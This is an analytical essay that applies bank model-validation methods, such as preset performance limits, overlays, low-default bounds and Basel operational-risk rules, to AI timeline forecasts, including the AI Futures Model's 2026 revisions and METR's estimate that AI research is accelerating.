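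Saks's overfitting correction always makes an AI forecast later, because it keeps the early end of the interval fixed and extends the late end. Correcting in only one direction is reasonable for trading strategies, because overfitting makes them look better than they are. But a forecaster who tries many assumptions can just as easily settle on a date that is too late, a problem Saks does not discuss. His full method moves the median of Cotra's 2020 forecast from about 2052 to 2075, partly because he treats her 10th-to-80th percentile range as a symmetric 95% interval. Progress since 2020 suggests that her date should have moved earlier instead.

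The formula is therefore a poor fit for AI forecasts, but the habits behind it are useful. Forecasters can publish a scoring rule with each forecast and disclose the alternatives they tried. Testers would then know what to compare with events and how much freedom the forecaster had to choose a convenient result.

### Testing inputs and testing feedback

Kwa wanted to backtest his simpler timeline model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible. The model mainly describes how AI speeds up AI research by automating it, and there was very little of this automation before 2025.

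His equations show why the older data are uninformative. If α, which measures the return to extra labour, is 0.2, automating 5% of research tasks raises research output by only 1%, far too little to detect in estimates of algorithmic progress, whereas automating 99% raises it 2.5-fold. Two versions of the model with very different values of α could therefore fit the past equally well but give completely different forecasts for the 2030s.

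The tests based on Cotra's growth rates and METR's time horizons check only the inputs to a forecast, such as how fast effective compute grows or how quickly AI masters longer tasks. Most of the graded predictions from *AI 2027* are about 2025, before AI's help with research was supposed to make a large difference. A model could pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong about takeoff, which depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the next round of research.

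To test the feedback, forecasters need to measure repeatedly how much research AI has automated and how fast algorithms are improving. They would also have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more chips and staff. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time, giving older AI systems the work that people now give to newer ones, and listing which tasks become automated each year.

Early results will be hard to interpret. With α at 0.2, going from 25% to 50% automation raises research output by about 8%. Going from 50% to 90% raises it by 38%, which would be much easier to detect, but by then AI would do most of the research. Forecasters can still state in advance how much uplift they expect at particular dates. For example, Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates, that uplift was 2x and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, imply 3x uplift in January 2027.

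## Monitoring and revising a model that misses

When a forecast fails a test, the model may need changing or the forecaster may have been unlucky. Banks try to decide in advance how large an error counts as a failure, so that nobody decides this while defending the model. The AIFM's builders revised their forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The November revision followed an estimate of AI's effect on research that was very unlikely under their model.

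### Limits set in advance

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds" but leaves each bank to choose the numbers. Suppose the home-loan model covers 10,000 loans and predicts that 2%, or 200, will default next year. If the loans defaulted independently, the total would fall between about 173 and 227 in 19 years out of 20. Borrowers share an economy, so the normal range is wider. The bank might decide to investigate if more than 250 loans default, and to stop using the model for capital if more than 300 do. It might also investigate a total below 130, which would suggest that the model had started predicting too many defaults.

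The bank has to choose these limits before the year begins. If it waits until 290 borrowers have defaulted, the model's developers can easily find reasons to set the limit at 300.

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold of this kind for AI progress itself, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought in November that the company had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Fixing the number at two in advance kept anyone from changing it later, but people could still disagree about whether progress had reached it.

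### Recalibration, redevelopment and overlays

Suppose 310 borrowers default, which is above the higher limit. What the bank should do depends on who they are.

If every kind of borrower defaulted about 50% more often than predicted, the bank can recalibrate the model, which means keeping the equations and re-estimating the parameters. But if nearly all the extra defaults came from borrowers whose fixed interest rate had just expired, and the model has no input for interest rates, recalibration would raise the predicted default rate for everyone. The total would be right for a year, but the prediction would be wrong for almost every borrower. The bank would need to redevelop the model by adding the missing input. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, re-estimating the old parameters removed about half of the forecast error, and the regulator would have needed new variables to remove more.

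An overlay suits a problem that the bank understands but cannot yet build into the model. For example, a model might forecast 200 defaults before a factory that employs 400 of the borrowers announces that it will close. If the bank expects one in ten of those workers to default as a result, it can add 40 defaults to the forecast. A useful record would include the original 200, the reason for the overlay, the calculation, the person who approved it, and the date or event that will end it. Without an end date, the 40 defaults may stay in the forecast after the workers have found new jobs. If the developers add local unemployment to the model while the overlay is still in place, the bank will count the factory's closure twice. The record also lets the bank check afterwards whether 240 or 200 was closer to the actual number of defaults.

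SR 26-2 accepts all of these remedies and leaves the choice to the bank's own policy.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A bank would call this update a recalibration. Kokotajlo and colleagues had switched to a new version of METR's time horizon measurements and added results for three new AI systems. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

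Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because one of the new systems, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This change of judgement may have been a good one, since an AI that is more useful than its time horizon suggests is evidence that a shorter horizon will be enough. But Opus 4.6 had also contributed to the faster doubling time, so a validator would check whether he had counted the same evidence twice.

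A rough calculation separates the effect of the shorter doubling time from that of the lower horizon requirement. It assumes an 80% horizon of three hours in April, a steady exponential trend and 2,000 working hours in a year. A three-year horizon is 60 months away if the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, and 44 months away if it doubles every 4. With the 4-month doubling time, lowering the requirement to one year reduces the wait to 38 months. The doubling time accounts for about 16 months of the change and the lower requirement for about 6. The AIFM's trend accelerates, so both effects would be smaller there, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months.

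The August update added methods based on uplift and revenue and changed some of the model's equations. In the new version, a better algorithm speeds up research only after the company has trained an AI with it, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The modellers also replaced an approximation that ignored AI's existing help with research and would have made AC arrive too early. Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030.

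The authors also clarified what they were forecasting. Their documentation had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming there would be none. From August, every date is conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster thinks AC has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows it down, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this. The unconditional probability is then 40%. If one update reports 40% and the next reports 50%, readers will think the forecaster has changed their mind, even though only the condition has changed.

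The condition also makes the forecast harder to test. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If AC arrives later than forecast, someone will have to decide whether the model was wrong or companies slowed down. The authors could make that decision easier by defining a slowdown now, for example as a pause of at least three months in training at the leading company.

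### The forecasters' overlays

Each author's published "all-things-considered" forecast includes an overlay on the model's output. Kokotajlo's August overlay moved the date of AC only one month earlier, because extrapolating from the pace of *AI 2027* gave a slightly earlier date than the model did.

Halstead gave the most detailed account of his changes. With his settings, the AIFM gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. One reason was that the model might have unknown flaws. He also suspected that AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and so limit its usefulness for coding. He had a reason to raise the figures too, because early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste, at least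 on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead combined all this into a single overlay, so if the modellers later add one of these factors to the AIFM, he will not know how much of the overlay to remove.

He adjusted takeoff lengths with an explicit rule. The AIFM leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which he thought would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. For example, an eight-year takeoff has a 50% chance of staying at eight years and a 25% chance each of being cut to five or two. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that nobody can speed up. Because he wrote the rule down, anyone can check it against his reason for it. The rule cuts only half of the takeoffs longer than five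 years to five years or less, so if the model produces many of them, the overlay is weaker than his argument implies.

Lifland moved AC later because of unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data, and, as in December, he made takeoff faster than the model did. He supported the first adjustment with his record. The old *AI 2027* model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he had moved the date to 2030. When he and his colleagues published this in mid-August, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By mid-November he expected an even more advanced milestone in 2027, which would make the old model's date more accurate than his. Neither date has arrived, so he was using one forecast as evidence for another.

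### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's AI was probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3x or 3x. It guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

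The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

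Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

People who redrew the public graph reached somewhat different conclusions. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted a single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. On that reading, part of the measured acceleration was a one-time gain. dprkay still thought the current pace might be about 2x, but also that the error bars were wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replied to the more extreme argument that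 there was a jump but no lasting change. He accepted that the public models alone could support it, but thought Anthropic's unreleased models ruled it out.

### From METR's estimate to a 1.7x speed-up

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If AI and all other causes each multiply the pace of progress, METR's two figures give this result:

speed-up due to AI = (overall pace)^0.8 = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

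The other causes then contribute a factor of 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. If the causes are instead treated as additive, so that AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, AI's factor is 1.8.

The table repeats the first calculation across METR's range. It also shows the result if AI caused only half of the acceleration, just below the majority that METR considered likely.

| Overall pace | Speed-up if AI caused 80% | Speed-up if AI caused 50% |
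|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (low end) | 1.23x | 1.14x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.31x | 1.18x |
| 2x (central estimate) | 1.74x | 1.41x |
| 3x (high end) | 2.41x | 1.73x |

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AIFM put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7x or more in November below 4%. His version was the most aggressive of the three, so Lifland's and Halstead's put it lower still. The 1.7x figure was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the same group had estimated overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up would be 1.23x and the AIFM might not have missed.

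### What one surprise can establish

Bayes' rule shows how far a result like this should reduce someone's confidence in a model. It requires a rival model, because evidence can count against one explanation only by fitting another better. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the AIFM with Kokotajlo's settings, and gives the other 20% to an imaginary faster model that put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x at 50%. The rule is:

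new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the AIFM is right) / P(evidence if the faster model is right)

The old odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the AIFM. If the reader knew for certain that the speed-up was at least 1.7x, that one observation would change the odds to 4 × 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.32, which gives the AIFM a probability of 24% and the faster model 76%.

But the reader only knows what METR estimated. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of publishing an estimate this high if the true speed-up was at least 1.7x, and a 15% chance if it was lower. The probability of such an estimate is then 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.15 = 0.168 under the AIFM, and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375 under the faster model. The new odds in favor of the AIFM are 4 × 0.168 / 0.375 = 1.8, which is a probability of 64%.

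| Chance of an estimate this high when the true speed-up is below 1.7x | How strongly the evidence favours the faster model | Remaining confidence in the AIFM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 to 1 | 24% |
| 5% | 4.5 to 1 | 47% |
| 15% | 2.2 to 1 | 64% |
| 30% | 1.4 to 1 | 73% |

These probabilities are invented, but in general, when an outcome is very unlikely under a model, even a modest chance of a mistaken measurement can explain much of the surprise. There is some reason to put METR's error rate towards the lower end. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Researchers who expect a small effect are less likely to find a large one through wishful reading of the data.

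Even if the result were certain, it would not show which part of the AIFM had failed, because a wrong parameter, a missing equation and bad luck could all produce the same number.

### New forecasts for 2027

The modellers responded in two ways. They first filtered the AIFM's simulations, keeping only those that matched the 1.7x speed-up and leaving the equations and parameter distributions unchanged. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. When the modellers also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the growth in most runs that match only the November figure.

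Filtering is a quick form of recalibration with the same weakness. It finds parameter values that let the existing equations produce 1.7x, even if the real cause is something the equations leave out. It also relies on unusual runs, since fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's settings would reach 1.7x by November. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, a claim that someone could test separately. A filter that weighted each run using METR's whole range would keep more of the slower runs.

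The authors also made several simple extrapolations:

| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent faster pace continues but does not increase |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing at its recent rate |
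| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| Staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and uplift grows exponentially |

The research taste method gives the later date when uncertainty in its parameters is included. The ECI method gives December if employees' past reports of uplift were accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up came afterwards. Most of these methods leave out the extra acceleration from further automation, which makes their dates for SAR later. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and several methods depend on data from a single company.

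In August even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on these figures.

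### Why the model missed

The authors considered wrong parameters and wrong equations as possible explanations, but they described their analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerned coding by AI systems that are close to an AC.

Cotra's article suggests a way to check one of the parameters. Progress in effective compute comes from better software and more computing power. In Thomas Kwa's model, software improves 5-fold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold. At those rates, if only software speeds up, a 1.7x overall speed-up requires software to improve 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and chips matter equally and the supply of chips does not change, the labour uplift has to be the square of 2.1, or about 4.5x.

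Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a coding uplift of only 2.5x by November, and he assumed that uplift for research labour as a whole would be lower than for coding. If METR is right, his figure for current uplift was probably too low. Cotra's calculation suggests the gap may be even larger. She started from a full doubling of progress and accounted for ideas becoming harder to find as research speeds up, which means AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She estimated a labour uplift of roughly 10x, with wide uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x. Her estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and chips matter equally. If chips mattered more, the same acceleration would require even more labour uplift.

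Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined the feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He became much more confident in the link from better AI to research labour, but changed his mind only slightly about the link from labour to research effort. A doubling of the pace without a chip shortage rules out the most pessimistic views of bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. He also thought research effort might produce more progress than he had assumed, since new training methods had made some recent gains easier.

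Davidson's analysis helps the AIFM's builders choose a remedy. If AI provides more labour than they thought, they can recalibrate the uplift parameters. If new training methods caused much of the acceleration, the inputs for algorithmic progress need changing instead, and AI's help with research may be close to what the model predicted. In that case, filtering the runs to match a 1.7x speed-up from AI would make the forecast worse.

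A limit set in August might have prompted this work sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic published an estimate of at least a 1.5x speed-up in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before his November article. In April, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. A schedule ensures regular reviews of the model, but a limit would also identify which results require a change. For example, the project could publish an 80% interval for the speed-up expected each quarter and investigate any estimate outside it. An accurate model would trigger an unnecessary investigation about once every five quarters, which is a small burden for a model this uncertain.

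All three updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier, but this is only weak evidence that the authors adjust too slowly. If each update had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. If an update in early 2027 also moves the dates earlier, the evidence will be somewhat stronger.

### Publishing before validation

The November update appeared five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues said they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They asked readers to send corrections.

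SR 26-2 lets a bank use an unvalidated model when the need is urgent, if the bank discloses the model's limitations and controls its use. The authors disclosed the limitations in their warning at the top of the post. Controlling the forecast's use was harder because they published it to influence a public debate and could not limit who repeated it.

The case for speed was strong. If SAR is likely to arrive by September 2027, a three-month validation would use up almost a third of the time left to prepare for it. Waiting would also have left the August forecasts in place after the authors had stopped believing them.

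But the update supported a demanding recommendation, to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, and its title said that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". That is a stronger claim than a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. A bank using an unvalidated model would normally limit the decisions that depend on it. The equivalent for a public forecast is to publish the filtered model's dates for speed-ups of 1.2x and 2.4x next to the date for 1.7x, and to say when a checked version will replace them. Readers could then see how far the case for a pause depends on METR's central estimate.

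## Validating models of events that have never happened

Nobody has yet built an Automated Coder (AC), so forecasters can't check its predicted arrival date against past arrivals. Banks have a similar problem with borrowers who almost never default, and with frauds and lawsuits large enough to ruin a bank. Statisticians found a partial answer for the loans, but regulators eventually stopped letting banks use their own models to set the minimum capital they must hold against frauds and lawsuits.

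### Loan portfolios with no defaults

A bank that lends to 100 very safe companies may go a year without a default, even though the true probability of default is above zero. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the highest default probability that is still reasonably consistent with the record.

Suppose each of *n* loans has the same probability *p* of defaulting within the year, and the defaults are independent. The chance of a year with no defaults is (1 − p)^n, which falls as *p* rises. At a confidence level of *c*, the bank rejects any value of *p* that would give such a year a chance below 1 − c. The highest value it cannot reject is the one for which:

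(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

Solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

With 100 loans and 95% confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.01, or about 3%. At 95% confidence, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of loans, so 300 loans give about 1%.

The bound is not a best estimate, because a year without defaults would be even more likely if the true probability were 0.01%. Pluto and Tasche doubted it would add much as a validation test, since experts' estimates would normally fall well below it. They left the confidence level to judgement but favoured moderate levels.

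Correlation weakens the bound, because a year without defaults may only mean that the economy was good. At the extreme, if all 100 companies would fail together or not at all, the bank has one observation instead of 100, and the bound rises from 3% to 95%. Pluto and Tasche repeated their calculation using the same kind of hidden-score model as the rating agencies, with a correlation of 0.12. These are their results for 300 loans:

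| Confidence | Bound if defaults are independent | Bound with a correlation of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% | 0.37% |
| 75% | 0.46% | 0.92% |
| 90% | 0.76% | 1.89% |
| 95% | 0.99% | 2.78% |
| 99% | 1.52% | 5.30% |

At 95% confidence, the 300 correlated loans provide about as much information as 106 independent ones. If the default probability were 2.78%, the chance of no defaults would be 0.2% in an average year and 44% in a year when the economy was two standard deviations better than average.

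AI companies' outcomes are correlated too, because the companies use similar algorithms and chips. If ten of them tried and failed to build an AC this year, those would not be ten independent failures. One new training method could let several of them succeed within months.

### When the probability is changing

A longer record helps only if the old years resemble the new ones. When Pluto and Tasche extended the record for the 300 correlated loans to five years without a default, the 95% bound fell from 2.78% to 0.37%. But they assumed a constant long-run yearly probability of default. A bank that began lending to weaker borrowers in the fifth year could not rely on the result.

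AI research got its name in 1956, and no AC arrived in the 70 years from then to 2025. If every year had the same probability, the formula would put it below 4.2% at 95% confidence, and an AC in 2027 would be unlikely. But the probability can't have been constant, because no computer in 1960 could have run an AC. If it instead grew by a fifth each year, the same 70 years would be consistent with a probability of up to 43% in 2025. If it doubled each year, the limit would be 86%. These growth rates are invented, but every timeline model has the probability rising as effective compute grows, so decades without an AC are very weak evidence about next year.

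The bound is more useful for testing a single AI system repeatedly. If an AI attempts 100 varied research projects that would each take a person a week, and fails them all, its success rate on similar projects is probably below 3%, assuming the failures are independent.

Pluto and Tasche also showed how to combine groups whose ranking is known, which works here too. If the AI also fails 20 month-long projects, those alone give a bound of 14%. If month-long projects are at least as hard as week-long ones, the tester can pool all 120 failures and get 2.5%. Either bound applies only to the AI that was tested, so a system released three months later would need a new bound.

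### A loss expected once in a thousand years

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of a bank's processes, people or systems, or from external events. It includes fraud, lawsuits and fines. Under the Basel II capital rules, US regulators required large banks to model this risk themselves. Each bank had to estimate the annual loss it would expect to exceed only once in a thousand years. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, point out that many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data.

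Most banks chose one distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for their size, then simulated many thousands of years. A hypothetical bank with 20 large losses in ten years shows the difficulty. At two losses a year, the once-in-a-thousand-years loss is the largest of about 2,000, and the bank has seen only 20. Suppose the median loss is $1 million and the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.29 about once in 2,000 draws, so the extreme loss is roughly:

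$1 million × e^(3.29σ)

This is $720 million if σ is 2, and $3.7 billion if σ is 2.5. Yet both values of σ imply similar ordinary losses. A quarter of losses would exceed $3.9 million if σ is 2 and $5.4 million if it is 2.5, and 20 losses are too few to distinguish these reliably. Ames and colleagues give an example from an unnamed US bank, whose data were almost equally consistent with capital requirements of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion.

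Banks tried to get more data by pooling records of their losses. One consortium had 65 members and about 350,000 recorded losses, but it removed details that could identify a bank. After several banks paid huge fines for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, those fines could raise the capital required under other banks' models, even if those banks had no part in setting the rate. Those banks could not easily show which losses were irrelevant to them.

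Banks also asked experts to imagine losses that had not yet happened. US regulators worried that banks would use this judgement to reduce their capital, and the industry believed that in practice regulators would only let it increase the requirement. Ames and colleagues wanted regulators to allow reductions too. They had a conflict of interest, because one of them, Scott, was a consultant to State Street. Operational risk made up 32% of State Street's risk-weighted assets, the total used to set a bank's capital requirement, which was the highest share among the eight US banks they compared. The tenfold range they pointed out, from the same data, is still a serious problem.

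The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed removing internal models from the operational risk capital requirement. The Committee argued that the models were inherently complex, that banks' methods differed too much to compare their results, and that the resulting variation had eroded confidence in reported capital ratios. The Committee's *Basel III* (2017) adopted the change.

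### The formula that replaced the models

The current rule, in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, starts with a measure of a bank's income and activity taken from its accounts. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with a total of €35 billion, this comes to €5.37 billion. The bank then multiplies the result by a factor based on its own losses:

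factor = ln[e − 1 + (15 × L / B)^0.8]

L is the bank's average annual loss over the past ten years, and B is the €5.37 billion. If L is €358 million, the factor is 1. If L is twice that, the capital requirement is only 24% higher. National supervisors can also set the factor to 1 for every bank.

The formula is stable and easy to check, but it discards a lot of information. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, in *Comments on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposal*, tested the 2016 version and found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risk changed. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, banks planned to keep using their own models for the separate review in which supervisors consider each bank's particular risks. The Committee had rejected the models only as a way to set minimum capital requirements that can be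 compared across banks.

AI timeline forecasts have the same weakness in their tails. Brendan Halstead's and Eli Lifland's August forecasts for AC had medians only a year apart but 90th percentiles more than 20 years apart. A government could reasonably use these forecasts to decide whether AC deserves attention this decade, but it should not rely on them to estimate the chance that AC takes more than 40 years.

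The closest AI equivalent of the Basel formula would be a rule based on measurements instead of forecast dates, so nobody would need to agree on a date for AC. For example, a government might require stricter security at any company whose AI more than doubles the pace of its research. But the Basel formula can rely on past losses because a bank normally survives them and keeps operating, whereas a rule for AI would have to take effect before the milestone.

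### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecast from a model is the probability of an event if the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the chance that it is not:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the event, and A means the argument for the estimate is sound. The model gives P(X|A). P(X|not A) is the probability someone would assign to the event after learning that the argument is unsound.

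Ord and colleagues studied disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the report is flawed.

They split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate, the model applies it adequately, and the calculations are correct. For an AI forecast, the theory might be that effective compute is a good guide to what AI can do. The model adds particular equations and parameters, and the calculation is the code. With invented probabilities of 80% for the theory, 75% for the model if the theory is adequate, and 95% for the code:

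P(A) = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.57

Now suppose the model gives AC a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and that without the model the forecaster would say 20%. The corrected probability is 0.40 × 0.57 + 0.20 × 0.43, or 31%. The table shows the effect of other starting figures:

| Model's probability | If the forecaster would otherwise say 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
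| 40% | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 95% | 56% | 63% | 76% |

Ord and colleagues considered the correction unimportant for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. The change is that small when the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. In the AI example the chance of a flaw is 43%, so the correction noticeably changes even a moderate forecast.

The hardest number to choose is P(X|not A). It should come from evidence that does not depend on the model, such as a survey of researchers or an estimate from a forecaster who distrusts effective compute. It should rarely be zero. Proving that a forecast of AC by 2028 rests on a bad equation lowers P(A), but AC may still arrive by 2028 for reasons the model left out.

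The formula also makes an overlay for unknown flaws easier to examine. Halstead cut a 70% forecast to 60%, partly to allow for such flaws. That cut could reflect a 25% chance that the model is unsound and a 30% probability of AC if it is, or 50% for both. Those are quite different opinions of the model, and readers would know which one the forecaster holds if the forecaster published both numbers.

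A second argument can reduce the chance of being wrong, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for using such arguments. Physicists expected any tiny black holes the collider made to evaporate at once. In case they didn't, the study argued that they would probably keep an electric charge, and that cosmic rays would then already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. In case that argument also failed, the study pointed out that any dangerous black holes would already have destroyed very dense stars, which still exist. The AIFM's three methods offer less protection because they share a simulation.

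### Whether to act on a flawed model

In the critique of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, titotal also objected that some people were "basing life decisions" on "shoddy toy models", and recommended plans that would still work if the forecast were badly wrong.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo defended publication, arguing that their model showed how they had arrived at their dates and that others could criticise it and build on it. They called it the "least bad" timelines model available and invited people to produce a better one. They also argued that waiting for data on every important factor was not feasible.

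The critique is good evidence for their first point. titotal could find the faults because the authors had published their code and reasoning, and they then agreed to fix several of the faults. But the correction came more than two months after publication, and most people who had already read the forecast probably never saw it.

Openness also works only if readers can tell which parts are guesses. Lifland admitted that the forecast did not prominently state how much it relied on judgement. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared that general readers would dismiss the forecast as useless, though he acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. A bank's developers could not leave out a limitation for that reason, because managers most need to know about the limitations that might change their decisions.

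One commenter offered a different defence, that the authors had used the model to check whether their broader view was plausible and had never derived that view from it. That would make the model's faults less serious. But according to Lifland, Kokotajlo, who was one of the people who knew its weaknesses best, moved his own date later, to 2028, in significant part because of the model.

A reader who works on AI governance praised titotal's technical work in a published response but rejected the advice, arguing that carrying on as before is also a bet because it relies on an unstated forecast that little will change soon. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger. They had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to launch or wait. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough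 and disputed probabilities. This is a good reason to use some estimate, but it doesn't favor the one from *AI 2027*.

The response also expressed doubt that robust plans exist in AI governance. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might take a government job immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise. Doing half of each could be a poor choice under either timeline.

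Whether that is true depends on how well each plan would work. This table gives invented scores out of 100 for three government plans:

| Plan | AC within two years | AC later |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 80 | 40 |
| Gradually building expertise | 10 | 80 |
| Some of each | 50 | 65 |

If the government wants the highest average score, the mixed plan is best whenever the chance of AC within two years is between 27% and 45%. A corrected forecast of 25–44%, like the middle row of the earlier table, is precise enough to choose the mixed plan, which is best over nearly all of that range and only slightly worse than the best plan at the bottom. titotal's advice works well here, and an exact date would add little.

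But suppose the mixed plan scores only 40 and 50, because half-measures accomplish very little. It is then never the best choice. Emergency measures are best if the chance is above 36% and gradual preparation is best if it is below, so the same 25–44% forecast doesn't show which to choose. The response is right about this case, and a better forecast would be valuable. Even so, the government only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 36%.

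Neither side of the dispute calculated scores like these. titotal's recommendation assumes that a good mixed plan exists, and the response assumes that it often doesn't. Whether one exists will vary from decision to decision, so it makes little sense to accept or reject a timeline model for all decisions at once.

It also matters whether people can undo a decision. The response listed things people had done because of short timelines, such as saving less for retirement and putting off having children, and argued that none would do irreversible damage if AI took longer. That is reasonable for a few years of lower savings but less convincing for putting off children, because fertility declines with age, and someone who waits five years for an AC that doesn't arrive may no longer be able to have them.

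## Independent review, inventories and records of limits

Few people who act on a timeline model can check its equations, so they rely on whoever reviewed it. A bank's managers do the same with the bank's models, so banks decide in advance who may review a model, what the reviewers must record, and who tracks the limits they find.

### The three conditions of effective challenge

Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, effective challenge requires reviewers with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

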